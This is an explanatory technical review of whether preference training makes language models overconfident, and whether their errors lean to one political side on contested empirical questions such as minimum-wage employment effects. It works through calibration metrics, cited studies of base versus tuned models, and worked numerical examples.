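# Does preference training distort factual calibration on politically charged empirical questions?

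## What would it mean for training to distort a model's factual confidence?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. To build the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which produces a base model. They then tune it towards answers that people prefer, or that a second model predicts people will prefer. This preference training helps to make a chatbot useful and polite, but it can also weaken calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On political topics, if the people whose preferences shape a model like some factual claims better than others, tuning could push the model's confidence towards one camp's version of the facts.

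One contested empirical claim is that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Evidence can in principle settle it, but political camps tend to disagree about it. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how two economic outlooks lead to different expectations. People who favour markets expect employers to hire less when labour costs more. People who favour government intervention expect higher pay to support demand and help employers fill vacancies, so that employment does not fall.

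A chatbot can go wrong on an empirical question in more than one way. In *The Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* (2019), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast the effects of a $15 federal minimum wage by 2025. Its median estimate was that 1.3 million fewer people would be employed, with about a two-thirds chance that the loss would fall between roughly zero and 3.7 million. If this was the best forecast available, a chatbot that predicted a rise in employment would get the direction wrong. One that called the loss of 1.3 million jobs certain would match the median but be overconfident, because it ignored the range. One that recommended the increase because better pay for many is worth some lost jobs would be making a value judgement, which no employment figure could refute.

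A model that keeps making such recommendations for the same side has a political lean. Most research on political bias in language models has measured such leans, usually with opinion questionnaires. As Lee and colleagues point out, these questionnaires do not measure whether a model also misjudges facts. For example, a model could favour a higher minimum wage and still report the job losses accurately.

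### The stages of training

The first stage of training is text prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and receives a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Suppose that 60% of texts continue a certain phrase about the minimum wage with "falls" and 40% with "holds". If the model gives "falls" a probability p and "holds" 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This is 0.98 at p = 0.9 and 0.696 at p = 0.7. It reaches its minimum, 0.673, at p = 0.6, and rises if the model gives "falls" either a higher or a lower probability than that.

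That argument covers single tokens, but a factual answer may run to a sentence and have many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to meanings. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, across all its phrasings, but is right only 60% of the time in such cases, shifting some probability away from that answer would lower the penalty. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of that type can lower the penalty. The rest of the argument rests on the plausible assumption that training on a huge body of text already makes such easy improvements. The model must also be able, in effect, to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts to write, so the argument does not apply when a model reasons at length before reaching a conclusion.

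*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter derivation of a weaker property. The derivation takes all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiplies their probabilities by a common factor, and rescales everything so that the total is still 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the penalty changes at a rate equal to the difference between the share of the model's own output that falls in the set and the share of real text that does. If the shares differ, a slightly larger or smaller factor would lower the penalty, so training has not yet minimized it.

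However, a model that is well calibrated about text can still be poorly calibrated about the world. Kalai and colleagues note that base models can reproduce errors in their training text. If four-fifths of what people write on some politically charged point is mistaken, a model that predicts their writing perfectly will give the mistaken claim more probability than the correct one. So although a base model is a baseline for measuring the effect of tuning, it may have a slant of its own.

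Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example conversations. This stage uses the same penalty as the previous one, so Xie, Liu and Yao (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026) expect it to favour calibration, provided that the examples represent the task. If the people who write the examples always answer firmly, the model learns to predict firm answers.

In preference training, developers usually show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice. In the standard version, an answer that scores one point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The score therefore predicts approval, and it rises with accuracy only to the extent that raters recognise accuracy and care about it. Few raters can check a claim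 about an employment effect in the time they have.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. The procedure gives no special reward for honest probabilities. Suppose "employment falls" earns an average reward of 0.6 and "employment holds" earns 0.4. A model that gives the first answer with probability q earns 0.4 + 0.2q on average, which is highest when q = 1. Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the starting model, which prevents it from always giving the same answer. With that penalty, the optimal odds are the starting odds multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts at 60%, with d = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 11 and the probability from 60% to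 92%, even though nothing about the labour market has changed.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For each answer, it divides the new probability by the probability under the starting model, and it trains the preferred answer's ratio to exceed the rejected one's. If the preferred answer goes from 0.6 to 0.9 and the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.1, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.25, and a wider gap would lower the DPO penalty further on that pair. As Xie and colleagues observe, the method depends only on relative improvement, so nothing ties the absolute probability of an answer to how often it is correct.

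Xie and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning and DPO inherently produce overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues make a weaker claim. Their argument for calibration does not cover models trained in these ways, but it does not rule out calibration in them either. The weaker claim seems right, because the outcome depends on what is rewarded. Rewarding accurate probabilities would push a model towards calibration, while rewarding answers that sound sure would push it away from calibration on every topic. Rewarding one political side's claims would multiply the odds the model gives to those claims in particular.

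Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The usual reward is one for a right answer and zero for anything else. Kalai and colleagues show that on benchmarks scored this way, a guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and the same arithmetic applies when the score is used as a training reward. A program can seldom check contested empirical claims, so if this training affects a model's confidence in them, it probably does so indirectly, through habits the model learned on other material.

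### Reading and scoring confidence

Calculating a calibration score requires the model's confidence in each claim and a verdict on whether the claim is true. Researchers can measure that confidence in several ways, and the results may differ.

One measure of confidence is answer probability, the probability a model assigns to giving a particular answer. Suppose a model is asked whether a minimum wage rise reduces employment, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45, "No" 0.30, and other ways of starting its reply the remaining 0.25. Xie and colleagues divide each permitted answer's probability by the total for all permitted answers, so "Yes" becomes 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. This correction is sensible for most quiz questions, but on a contested question some of the discarded 0.25 may have belonged to "It depends", which could be the best answer.

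A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or figures, and it may reply that it is 80% sure. Another method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses to each question, use a second model to group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the confidence, so 35 matching answers out of 50 give 0.70. The three methods have now given the imaginary model confidences of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70 on the same question.

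Which measure of confidence to use depends on the purpose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that a model may be well calibrated in its token probabilities but badly calibrated in what it states, or the reverse, and that users see only the text, including any hedging or refusal. Stated confidence is therefore closest to what misleads people. It is less suitable for comparing a model before and after tuning, because a base model has not been trained to rate its own certainty when asked. Answer probabilities and repeated samples are available for both versions.

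The definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they use. A forecaster can match the overall average without being calibrated. If they alternate between 90% and 10%, but it rains on half the days in each group, their average forecast of 50% is correct even though each forecast is 40 percentage points away from the actual frequency of rain.

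Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the failure. It sorts claims into bands by confidence, takes the difference in each band between average confidence and the share of claims that are true, ignores the sign, and averages the differences in proportion to the number of claims:

ECE = Σ (claims in band ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

Suppose a model assesses 100 claims. It gives 40 of them a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those are true, so the share that is true equals its confidence. It gives the other 60 a confidence of 0.9, but only 45 of those are true, which is a share of 0.75 and a difference of 0.15. Weighting each group's difference by its share of the claims gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

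The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so it doesn't require grouping claims into confidence bands. A confidence of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is false. If 80% of such claims are true, the average is 0.16. A model that gave the same claims 0.95 would average about 0.18, so inflating its confidence would make its score worse.

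ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently, and ECE is easier to improve without telling true claims from false ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always giving the overall rate of correct answers as its confidence. If half the claims in a set are true, a model that gives every claim 0.5 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. A second model that gives 0.9 to every true claim and 0.1 to every false one has a worse ECE, 0.10, but a better Brier score, 0.01. The second model is more useful for deciding which claims to believe.

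### Three kinds of distortion

Neither score, taken over all claims together, can identify a political distortion. At least three different changes might follow from preference training.

General overconfidence means that a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy on all kinds of questions, including chemistry and geography. It would do harm on political topics, but no more than on other topics.

Tuning causes extra error on charged topics if it worsens calibration more on contested claims than on uncontested ones of similar difficulty. If tuning raises average overconfidence from 0.02 to 0.06 on uncontested claims and from 0.02 to 0.14 on contested ones, the general effect accounts for 0.04 of the rise on contested claims, and the remaining 0.08 is specific to them. An evaluator needs the base model to check whether the problem existed before tuning, and the matched set of uncontested claims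 to check whether contested claims look special only because they are hard.

Directional error favours one political side more often or more heavily than the other. A person who judged evidence by whether the conclusion was welcome would be expected to err in the same way. To detect directional error, an evaluator has to score the two sides' claims separately. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) describes the general technique of dividing inputs into groups and computing calibration within each, since a model may be more confident in some domains than in others. Here the groups are claims that please the left and claims that please the right. For each group, the evaluator subtracts the share of claims that are true from the model's average confidence, then subtracts the right's result from the left's.

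Suppose a base model gives left-pleasing claims an average confidence of 0.62, and 60% of them are true. It gives right-pleasing claims 0.57, and 55% are true. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.02 for both groups, so the gap between the two errors is zero. A fair measure should not penalise the model for being more confident in the left-pleasing claims, because more of them are true in this set. After tuning, average confidence is 0.74 for the left-pleasing claims and 0.52 for the right-pleasing ones. The errors are now +0.14 and −0.03, a gap of 0.17. The tuned model is overconfident in the left-pleasing claims and slightly underconfident in the right-pleasing ones.

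Now suppose tuning had raised confidence to 0.74 on the left's claims and 0.69 on the right's. Both errors would be +0.14, so the gap would again be zero. The table shows the three cases. The ECE values assume that the two groups are the same size and that every claim in a group receives the group's average confidence.

| Model | Confidence, left-pleasing (60% true) | Confidence, right-pleasing (55% true) | Errors | Gap | ECE |
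|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.62 | 0.57 | +0.02 and +0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Tuned, one-sided | 0.74 | 0.52 | +0.14 and −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.085 |
| Tuned, equally overconfident | 0.74 | 0.69 | +0.14 and +0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

The equally overconfident model has the highest ECE of the three but no directional error. A higher ECE after tuning therefore does not establish political bias, and a small ECE does not rule it out. Evaluators need both ECE and the gap, because the gap is computed from averages, so large errors in opposite directions within one side's claims can cancel out, as they do for the forecaster who alternates between 90% and 10%.

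### Establishing what is true

All of these calculations assume that we know the share of true claims. For the minimum wage we don't, despite extensive research. In April 2024 California raised the minimum for workers at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, examined two official data sources and found that employment was about 3.5% lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same two sources. In a conventional comparison with other places, each 1% rise in wages went with a 0.19% fall in employment. When Dube reweighted the comparison group to match California's earlier path, the fall shrank to 0.04%, and across 32 specifications the estimates ranged from a fall of 0.29% to a rise of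 0.26%. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, found no reduction in employment using job postings, payroll data and mobile phone locations.

Reviews of the wider literature do not settle whether minimum wages reduce employment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* reports a median effect of essentially zero in studies of broad groups of workers. UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026) summarises a review by David Neumark and Peter Shirley in which most US studies find lower employment, especially among younger and less-educated workers. Both can be true, because most studies can find some loss while the typical loss across a broad group is very small. A model that endorsed either would therefore be repeating a defensible summary.

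Some of the disagreement is about how to measure employment. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalysed 138 state minimum wage increases for which earlier research had found no job losses. That research divided employment by each state's current population. If a state goes from 1,000 jobs and 2,000 people to 990 jobs and 1,980 people, the ratio stays at one half even though ten jobs are gone. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez used a fixed population figure instead, they found significant losses. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) gives an argument for using current population, which is that if people leave a state for unrelated reasons, jobs will leave with them, and those losses shouldn't be attributed to the minimum wage.

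The wording of a claim can matter as much as the data. The Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, asked whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states. Abhijit Banerjee asked in response whether a 1% fall in employment alongside a doubling of wages would count, and over what period. Judith Chevalier noted that the question said "lower" and not "substantially lower", and that no existing study could rule out some effect. In an earlier poll that did use "substantially lower", 26% of the economists agreed, 24% disagreed and the largest group was uncertain, according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*.

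The claim that "crime is rising" also has no truth value until someone specifies the measure, the place and the dates. The United States has two main national measures, the FBI's count of offences known to the police and a household survey that also includes unreported offences. For 2022, the FBI's first figures showed a slight fall in violent crime, while the survey showed a rise. The choice of years matters too. A series that begins in the early 1990s shows a long decline, while one that runs from 2019 to 2020 shows a jump in murders.

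An evaluator can respond by keeping only claims with a clear answer, but this excludes many of those on which people disagree. An evaluator can also count acknowledging the dispute as the correct answer. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, by Fane and Surdeanu, tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims from the public database Wikidata and found that none reliably recognised the dispute. This approach risks the opposite error, false balance, where a model presents a settled claim as disputed in order to seem neutral.

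A mistake about which claims are true can reverse a finding. In the worked example, the gap grew by 0.17 after tuning. That change depends only on the model's confidence before and after, because the shares of true claims stay the same and cancel out. Whether it was a distortion, however, does depend on those shares. Suppose a better reading of the evidence showed that 72% of the left-pleasing claims and 50% of the right-pleasing ones were true. The base model's errors would then be −0.10 on left-pleasing claims and +0.07 on right-pleasing ones, a gap of 0.17 in the right's favour. Tuning would have removed this bias, since the tuned model's error would be +0.02 on both sides.

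Testing for political distortion also requires deciding which side each claim favors. Lee and colleagues began with 10,490 cause-and-effect findings from economics and finance journals. They asked four language models what effect a supporter of intervention and a supporter of markets would each expect, without showing them the published result, and took majority votes. The two expectations differed in 1,056 cases. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 findings, and one accepted about 94% of the classifications and the other 98%. This gives the labels some support, but the professors were reviewing existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. The four models also came from some of the same families that Lee and colleagues later tested. Lee and colleagues count the result reported in each study as correct. Studies of California's fast-food workers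 disagree, so under that standard the right answer would depend on which paper the question came from.

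## Does tuning make models overconfident in general?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published calibration plots for the base model and the tuned model. Both plots used a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave to each of the four options, sorted these probabilities into bands, and checked what share of the options in each band were correct. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, while the tuned model's ECE was 0.074.

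OpenAI kept the base model private and disclosed little about how it had tuned GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell which stage of tuning had caused the change. Researchers have since made the same comparison on open models, whose developers publish both the base and tuned versions. They mostly use questions from exams, trivia and mathematics, so their results provide a nonpolitical baseline for measuring any further effect of tuning on political questions.

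### Open models before and after tuning

Nakkiran and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled responses that agreed in meaning. They used two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, and asked for answers as a single word or phrase, as a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning.

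Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. A small model gets more answers wrong, but its sampled answers also differ more often, so its confidence is lower. The tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning also made calibration worse, though not always in the same direction. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make different mistakes, the model's confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer on problems like this is almost always right. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

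Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their result for base models to hold everywhere, and they name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a likely exception. Good calibration on trivia therefore does not guarantee good calibration on contested empirical claims, where common beliefs may also be wrong.

A second comparison separates the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, which marks text as the user's or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

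| | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.217 | 0.232 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7%, ECE by 13.1% and the Brier score by 6.5%. These are percentage points, since the average ECE roughly tripled from 0.062, and a relative rise of 13.1% would have taken it only to 0.070. The chat format added another 2.7 points. The Brier score should fall when a model gets more answers right, but it rose, so the damage to the probabilities outweighed the gain in accuracy.

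The averages hide large differences between models. Tuning raised the ECE of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.057 to 0.080, and that of the smallest Gemma model from 0.062 to 0.384. Researchers therefore cannot correct a model's result on political questions by subtracting a standard amount of overconfidence.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. These errors are particularly harmful because software that sends doubtful answers to a person for checking would let them through. On about 22,000 trivia questions, five base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, while their tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061.

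Part of this increase may come from how Huang and colleagues ran the test. The tuned models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the base models on it, although tuning raised accuracy on MMLU. If a model's accuracy falls by ten points and its confidence stays the same, it becomes ten points more overconfident. Qwen3 8B's ECE rose the most, from 0.042 to 0.400, and its eight-point fall in accuracy could explain about 0.08 of that rise.

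The chat format also mattered more than it did on MMLU. Huang and colleagues gave three of the tuned models the base models' plain prompts and counted the confident errors again:

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that the changes to the model itself account for most of the increase. Their counts barely support this for Mistral, where about half of the increase remained with the plain prompt, and don't support it for Qwen, where about a third remained, or Llama, where about 15% did. But every tuned model made at least four times as many confident errors as its base model on identical prompts, so the format cannot explain the whole increase.

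### How reward changes an answer's probability

The rule that preference training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in reward, follows from what the training maximises. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) for the tuned model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

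The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the penalty for straying from the starting model, and β is its strength. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can bring no gain. This requires r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] to have the same value for every answer. Setting the values for answers A and B equal and rearranging gives

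ln[π(A)/π(B)] = ln[π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β

When A and B are the only answers, each logarithm is the log-odds of A, so the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. DPO leads to the same equation because the reward implied by a DPO model is β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant that cancels in the reward difference.

Suppose the starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, the reward for "yes" is one point higher than for "no", and β is 0.5. The starting log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Adding the reward difference divided by β, 1/0.5 = 2, gives 2.85, or a probability of about 0.945.

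Whether 0.945 is too high depends on how often the reward favours the correct answer. Suppose that, on a large set of training questions, the starting model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. If the reward always favours that answer, perhaps because it sounds more familiar, confidence rises to 0.945 while accuracy stays at 70%, and the Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.27. If the reward always favours the correct answer, the wrong answers that had 0.70 fall to 0.24. The model is then underconfident, because it prefers the correct answer on every question but gives it a probability of only 0.945 or 0.76.

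Real raters fall somewhere between these extremes, and Bayes' rule gives the appropriate change for them. If raters choose the correct answer with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, their choice should move the log-odds by ln[a/(1 − a)]. For raters who are right 60% of the time, this is 0.41, which would raise the model's probability from 0.70 to 0.78. Moving the log-odds by 2 would make sense only if raters were right 88% of the time. Standard preference training doesn't tie the reward difference or β to the raters' accuracy, so the model can easily become much more confident than their judgements justify.

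### Answer probability and belief

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, raised an objection in an online discussion of the GPT-4 plots. Suppose a model's best estimate is that A has an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance. A user wants to hear A every time, or better, "probably A", rather than B one time in five. A base model predicts what text comes next, so its probabilities can reflect its uncertainty. A tuned model produces whatever answer should earn the highest rating. If it can say only "yes" or "no", it may always choose the more likely one, which looks like terrible calibration on a plot even if its estimate is still 80%.

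The equation supports him. Suppose raters always recognise the truth and give one point to a correct answer and zero to a wrong one. On a new question where the model's evidence gives A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance, the expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. If the model starts by answering A with probability 0.80 and β is 0.1, training on many such questions pushes that probability above 0.999. Although the raters made no mistakes, the probability of answering A no longer measures the model's belief, because the evidence for A is no stronger than before.

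Further support comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on a Mistral model's internal activity to distinguish its confident correct answers from its confident errors. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the middle layers, the classifiers scored 0.75 to 0.78 for the base model and 0.77 to 0.79 after DPO. The tuned model's internal activity therefore still contained information about which answers were likely to be right, although its output probabilities no longer reflected that information well.

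Christiano's objection weakens the case that tuning makes models misjudge the evidence. It applies to the GPT-4 plots, the MMLU averages in the table and the counts of confident errors. It also applies to Nakkiran and colleagues' results, because a model that always gives the likelier answer will give it in all 50 samples. But another participant in the discussion noted that the tuned GPT-4 was much better calibrated when it gave an option a probability of 10–40% than when it gave one 60–90%, and the objection does not explain this difference. It also does not solve the problem for someone whose software relies on answer probabilities to catch mistakes.

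Repeated sampling may therefore fail to reveal a tuned model's uncertainty. Huang and colleagues drew ten new responses, with moderate randomness, to each question that had produced a confident error, and 68% of the errors came back unchanged. When they used disagreement between samples to separate right answers from wrong ones, the AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones.

### Confidence that models state

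Stated confidence can still be valid evidence despite the objection, because a model that always answers "A" can also say it is only 80% sure. Christiano thought that RLHF probably doesn't reward accurate statements of confidence, since reward models are poor at fine quantitative trade-offs. He expected tuned and base models to be about equally well calibrated when asked for a probability, and both to be less well calibrated than the probabilities a base model assigns to its answers.

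Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results suggest that he was too optimistic about the tuned models. They presented each MMLU option to the six pairs of models as the answer and asked how confident each model was that it was correct. When models replied with a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models, 0.55 for tuned models with a plain prompt and 0.61 for tuned models in the chat format. When models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", the averages were 0.34, 0.45 and 0.50. Tuning made the stated confidence of all six models less well calibrated on both scales.

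This test is harsh, since three-quarters of the answers were wrong and a model that always replied "25%" would have had an ECE of zero. The model would also not have chosen many of the answers itself. The results therefore show that tuned models assign too much confidence to wrong answers they are shown, which is not quite the same as overconfidence in answers they choose freely. An earlier study by Katherine Tian and colleagues, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Both findings can be true, because a tuned model's stated confidence could be less well calibrated than a base model's and still be the best measure available for the tuned model.

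Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's. On average, the tuned models gave it 18 percentage points more confidence when it was in their own turn, or 27 points more when they expressed confidence in phrases, whether the answer was right or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 11 and 22 points. A model's confidence in all four options should add up to 100%, but the average totals were 198% to 315% for its own answers and 135% to 243% for the user's. Moving an answer into the user's turn before asking about it therefore removes some of the overconfidence without retraining.

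### Rewards for sounding sure

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, examined reward models as a possible cause of overconfidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, which marks one answer to each prompt as better. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then gave each answer a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), that was unrelated to its quality.

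In two versions of the test, the reward model compared two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score attached and the other with a low one. One version used the better answers and the other used the worse ones. A reward model that tracked quality would prefer high confidence only on the better answers, but the models Leng and colleagues tested consistently preferred it on both. In another version, the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one. The reward models then chose the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

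Training on such rewards could make a model express more certainty regardless of its accuracy. To test this, Leng and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, to compare two models before and after preference training. One was trained with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method often used in RLHF. The models' stated confidence scores were spread out before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

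However, the effect on calibration was smaller and less consistent than the paper suggests. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but it reduced the ECE of stated confidence in 9 of 12 tests of their Llama 3 model. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 as accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, average confidence rose only from about 0.93 to 0.94. Confidence was already near its maximum, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed as the model became more accurate. For their Mistral model, PPO raised ECE in five of the six direct-answer tests, but never by more than 0.017.

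Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, PPO-M, they first trained the reward model further on pairs of better and worse answers, showing each answer once with high confidence and once with low confidence. They trained it to score the better answer higher when its confidence was high, and the worse answer higher when its confidence was low. They then ran PPO as usual with the corrected reward model.

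PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence statement, obtains a reward r for the answer by itself, and compares r with a running average m of recent rewards. With stated confidence s on a scale from 0 to 1, the model receives

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 0.4. An answer that scores 1.0 receives a total of 1.48 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.52 if it states 10%. An answer that scores −0.2 receives −0.68 at 90% confidence and 0.28 at 10%. Higher confidence now raises the total only when the answer scores above the average.

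Both corrections reduced ECE in most tests without much loss of accuracy. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.121, and PPO-C lowered it to 0.046. But the AUROC of stated confidence hardly changed, at 0.58 for ordinary PPO, 0.56 for PPO-M and 0.58 for PPO-C. The corrections mostly lowered stated confidence overall, without making it any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

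PPO-M and PPO-C train a model to be confident in preferred or high-scoring answers without checking whether they are true. This is reasonable when raters can recognise good answers. But if raters prefer the wrong answer on a contested empirical claim, both methods would train the model to be confident in it.

### Which stage of tuning is responsible?

Most comparisons of base and tuned models cover the whole tuning process, so they cannot show whether preference training or SFT worsened calibration. A few studies have tested models between these stages. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B were fairly well calibrated, while the version also trained with DPO was much worse. This fits their theory, which covers SFT but not DPO.

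Huang and colleagues found a larger role for SFT. They tested every stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented method for tuning Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 22,000 trivia questions. Answers were about three tokens long at each stage, so length differences should not distort the comparison. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
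|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors quadrupled after SFT, but confident correct answers also doubled, so the error count alone overstates the harm. Among confident answers, the share that were wrong rose by about four points after SFT, before any preference training, and by about four more after DPO. These percentages don't directly measure overconfidence, because the 0.95 threshold applies to the average probability per token, and a three-token answer can reach it with a total probability of only 0.86, but the upward trend is still clear.

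Xie and colleagues got the opposite result for SFT. They trained copies of one small Qwen model on identical data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to PPO. SFT reduced the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. But the data included examples in which the model had to judge whether an answer was correct, so SFT directly trained it to recognize likely errors. The original model had also already been through reinforcement learning, which left plenty of overconfidence to remove. Ordinary SFT uses conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully and often firmly, and few of them train a model to recognize its likely errors. The effect of SFT on calibration probably depends on which kind of example developers use.

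The Tülu results also show confident errors increasing during reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where human preferences play no direct part. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes a similar effect in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model became more accurate on a set of competition problems, but its confidence also rose, including on wrong answers, and a measure of its overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute such results to developers who optimise accuracy and rarely measure calibration. If they are right, a model could become overconfident about the minimum wage even if no rater had expressed a view on it.

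A model can be too confident in all its answers and still be more confident in the right ones, so its confidence can remain useful after reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares training methods for models that reason step by step. After SFT, confidence was most useful partway through a solution, for deciding when the model could stop, whereas after reinforcement learning it was most useful at the end, for picking the more reliable of several finished solutions.

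## Are tuned models less accurate on contested claims, and do their errors favour one side?

Tuning tends to make models overconfident about trivia and exam questions, which don't divide people politically. On contested empirical claims, tuned models might also be less accurate, and their errors might favour one side. The largest test of both possibilities comes from economics, where thousands of published estimates can serve as an answer key.

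### Economic cause and effect

Lee and colleagues gave each of 20 tuned models a paragraph of background from a published study, named a cause and an outcome, and asked what the effect was. The model could answer that the cause increased the outcome, decreased it, had no statistically significant effect, or had mixed effects that varied between groups or methods. Thirteen were closed models (their developers sell access but keep the models private) from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok families. The other seven were open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families.

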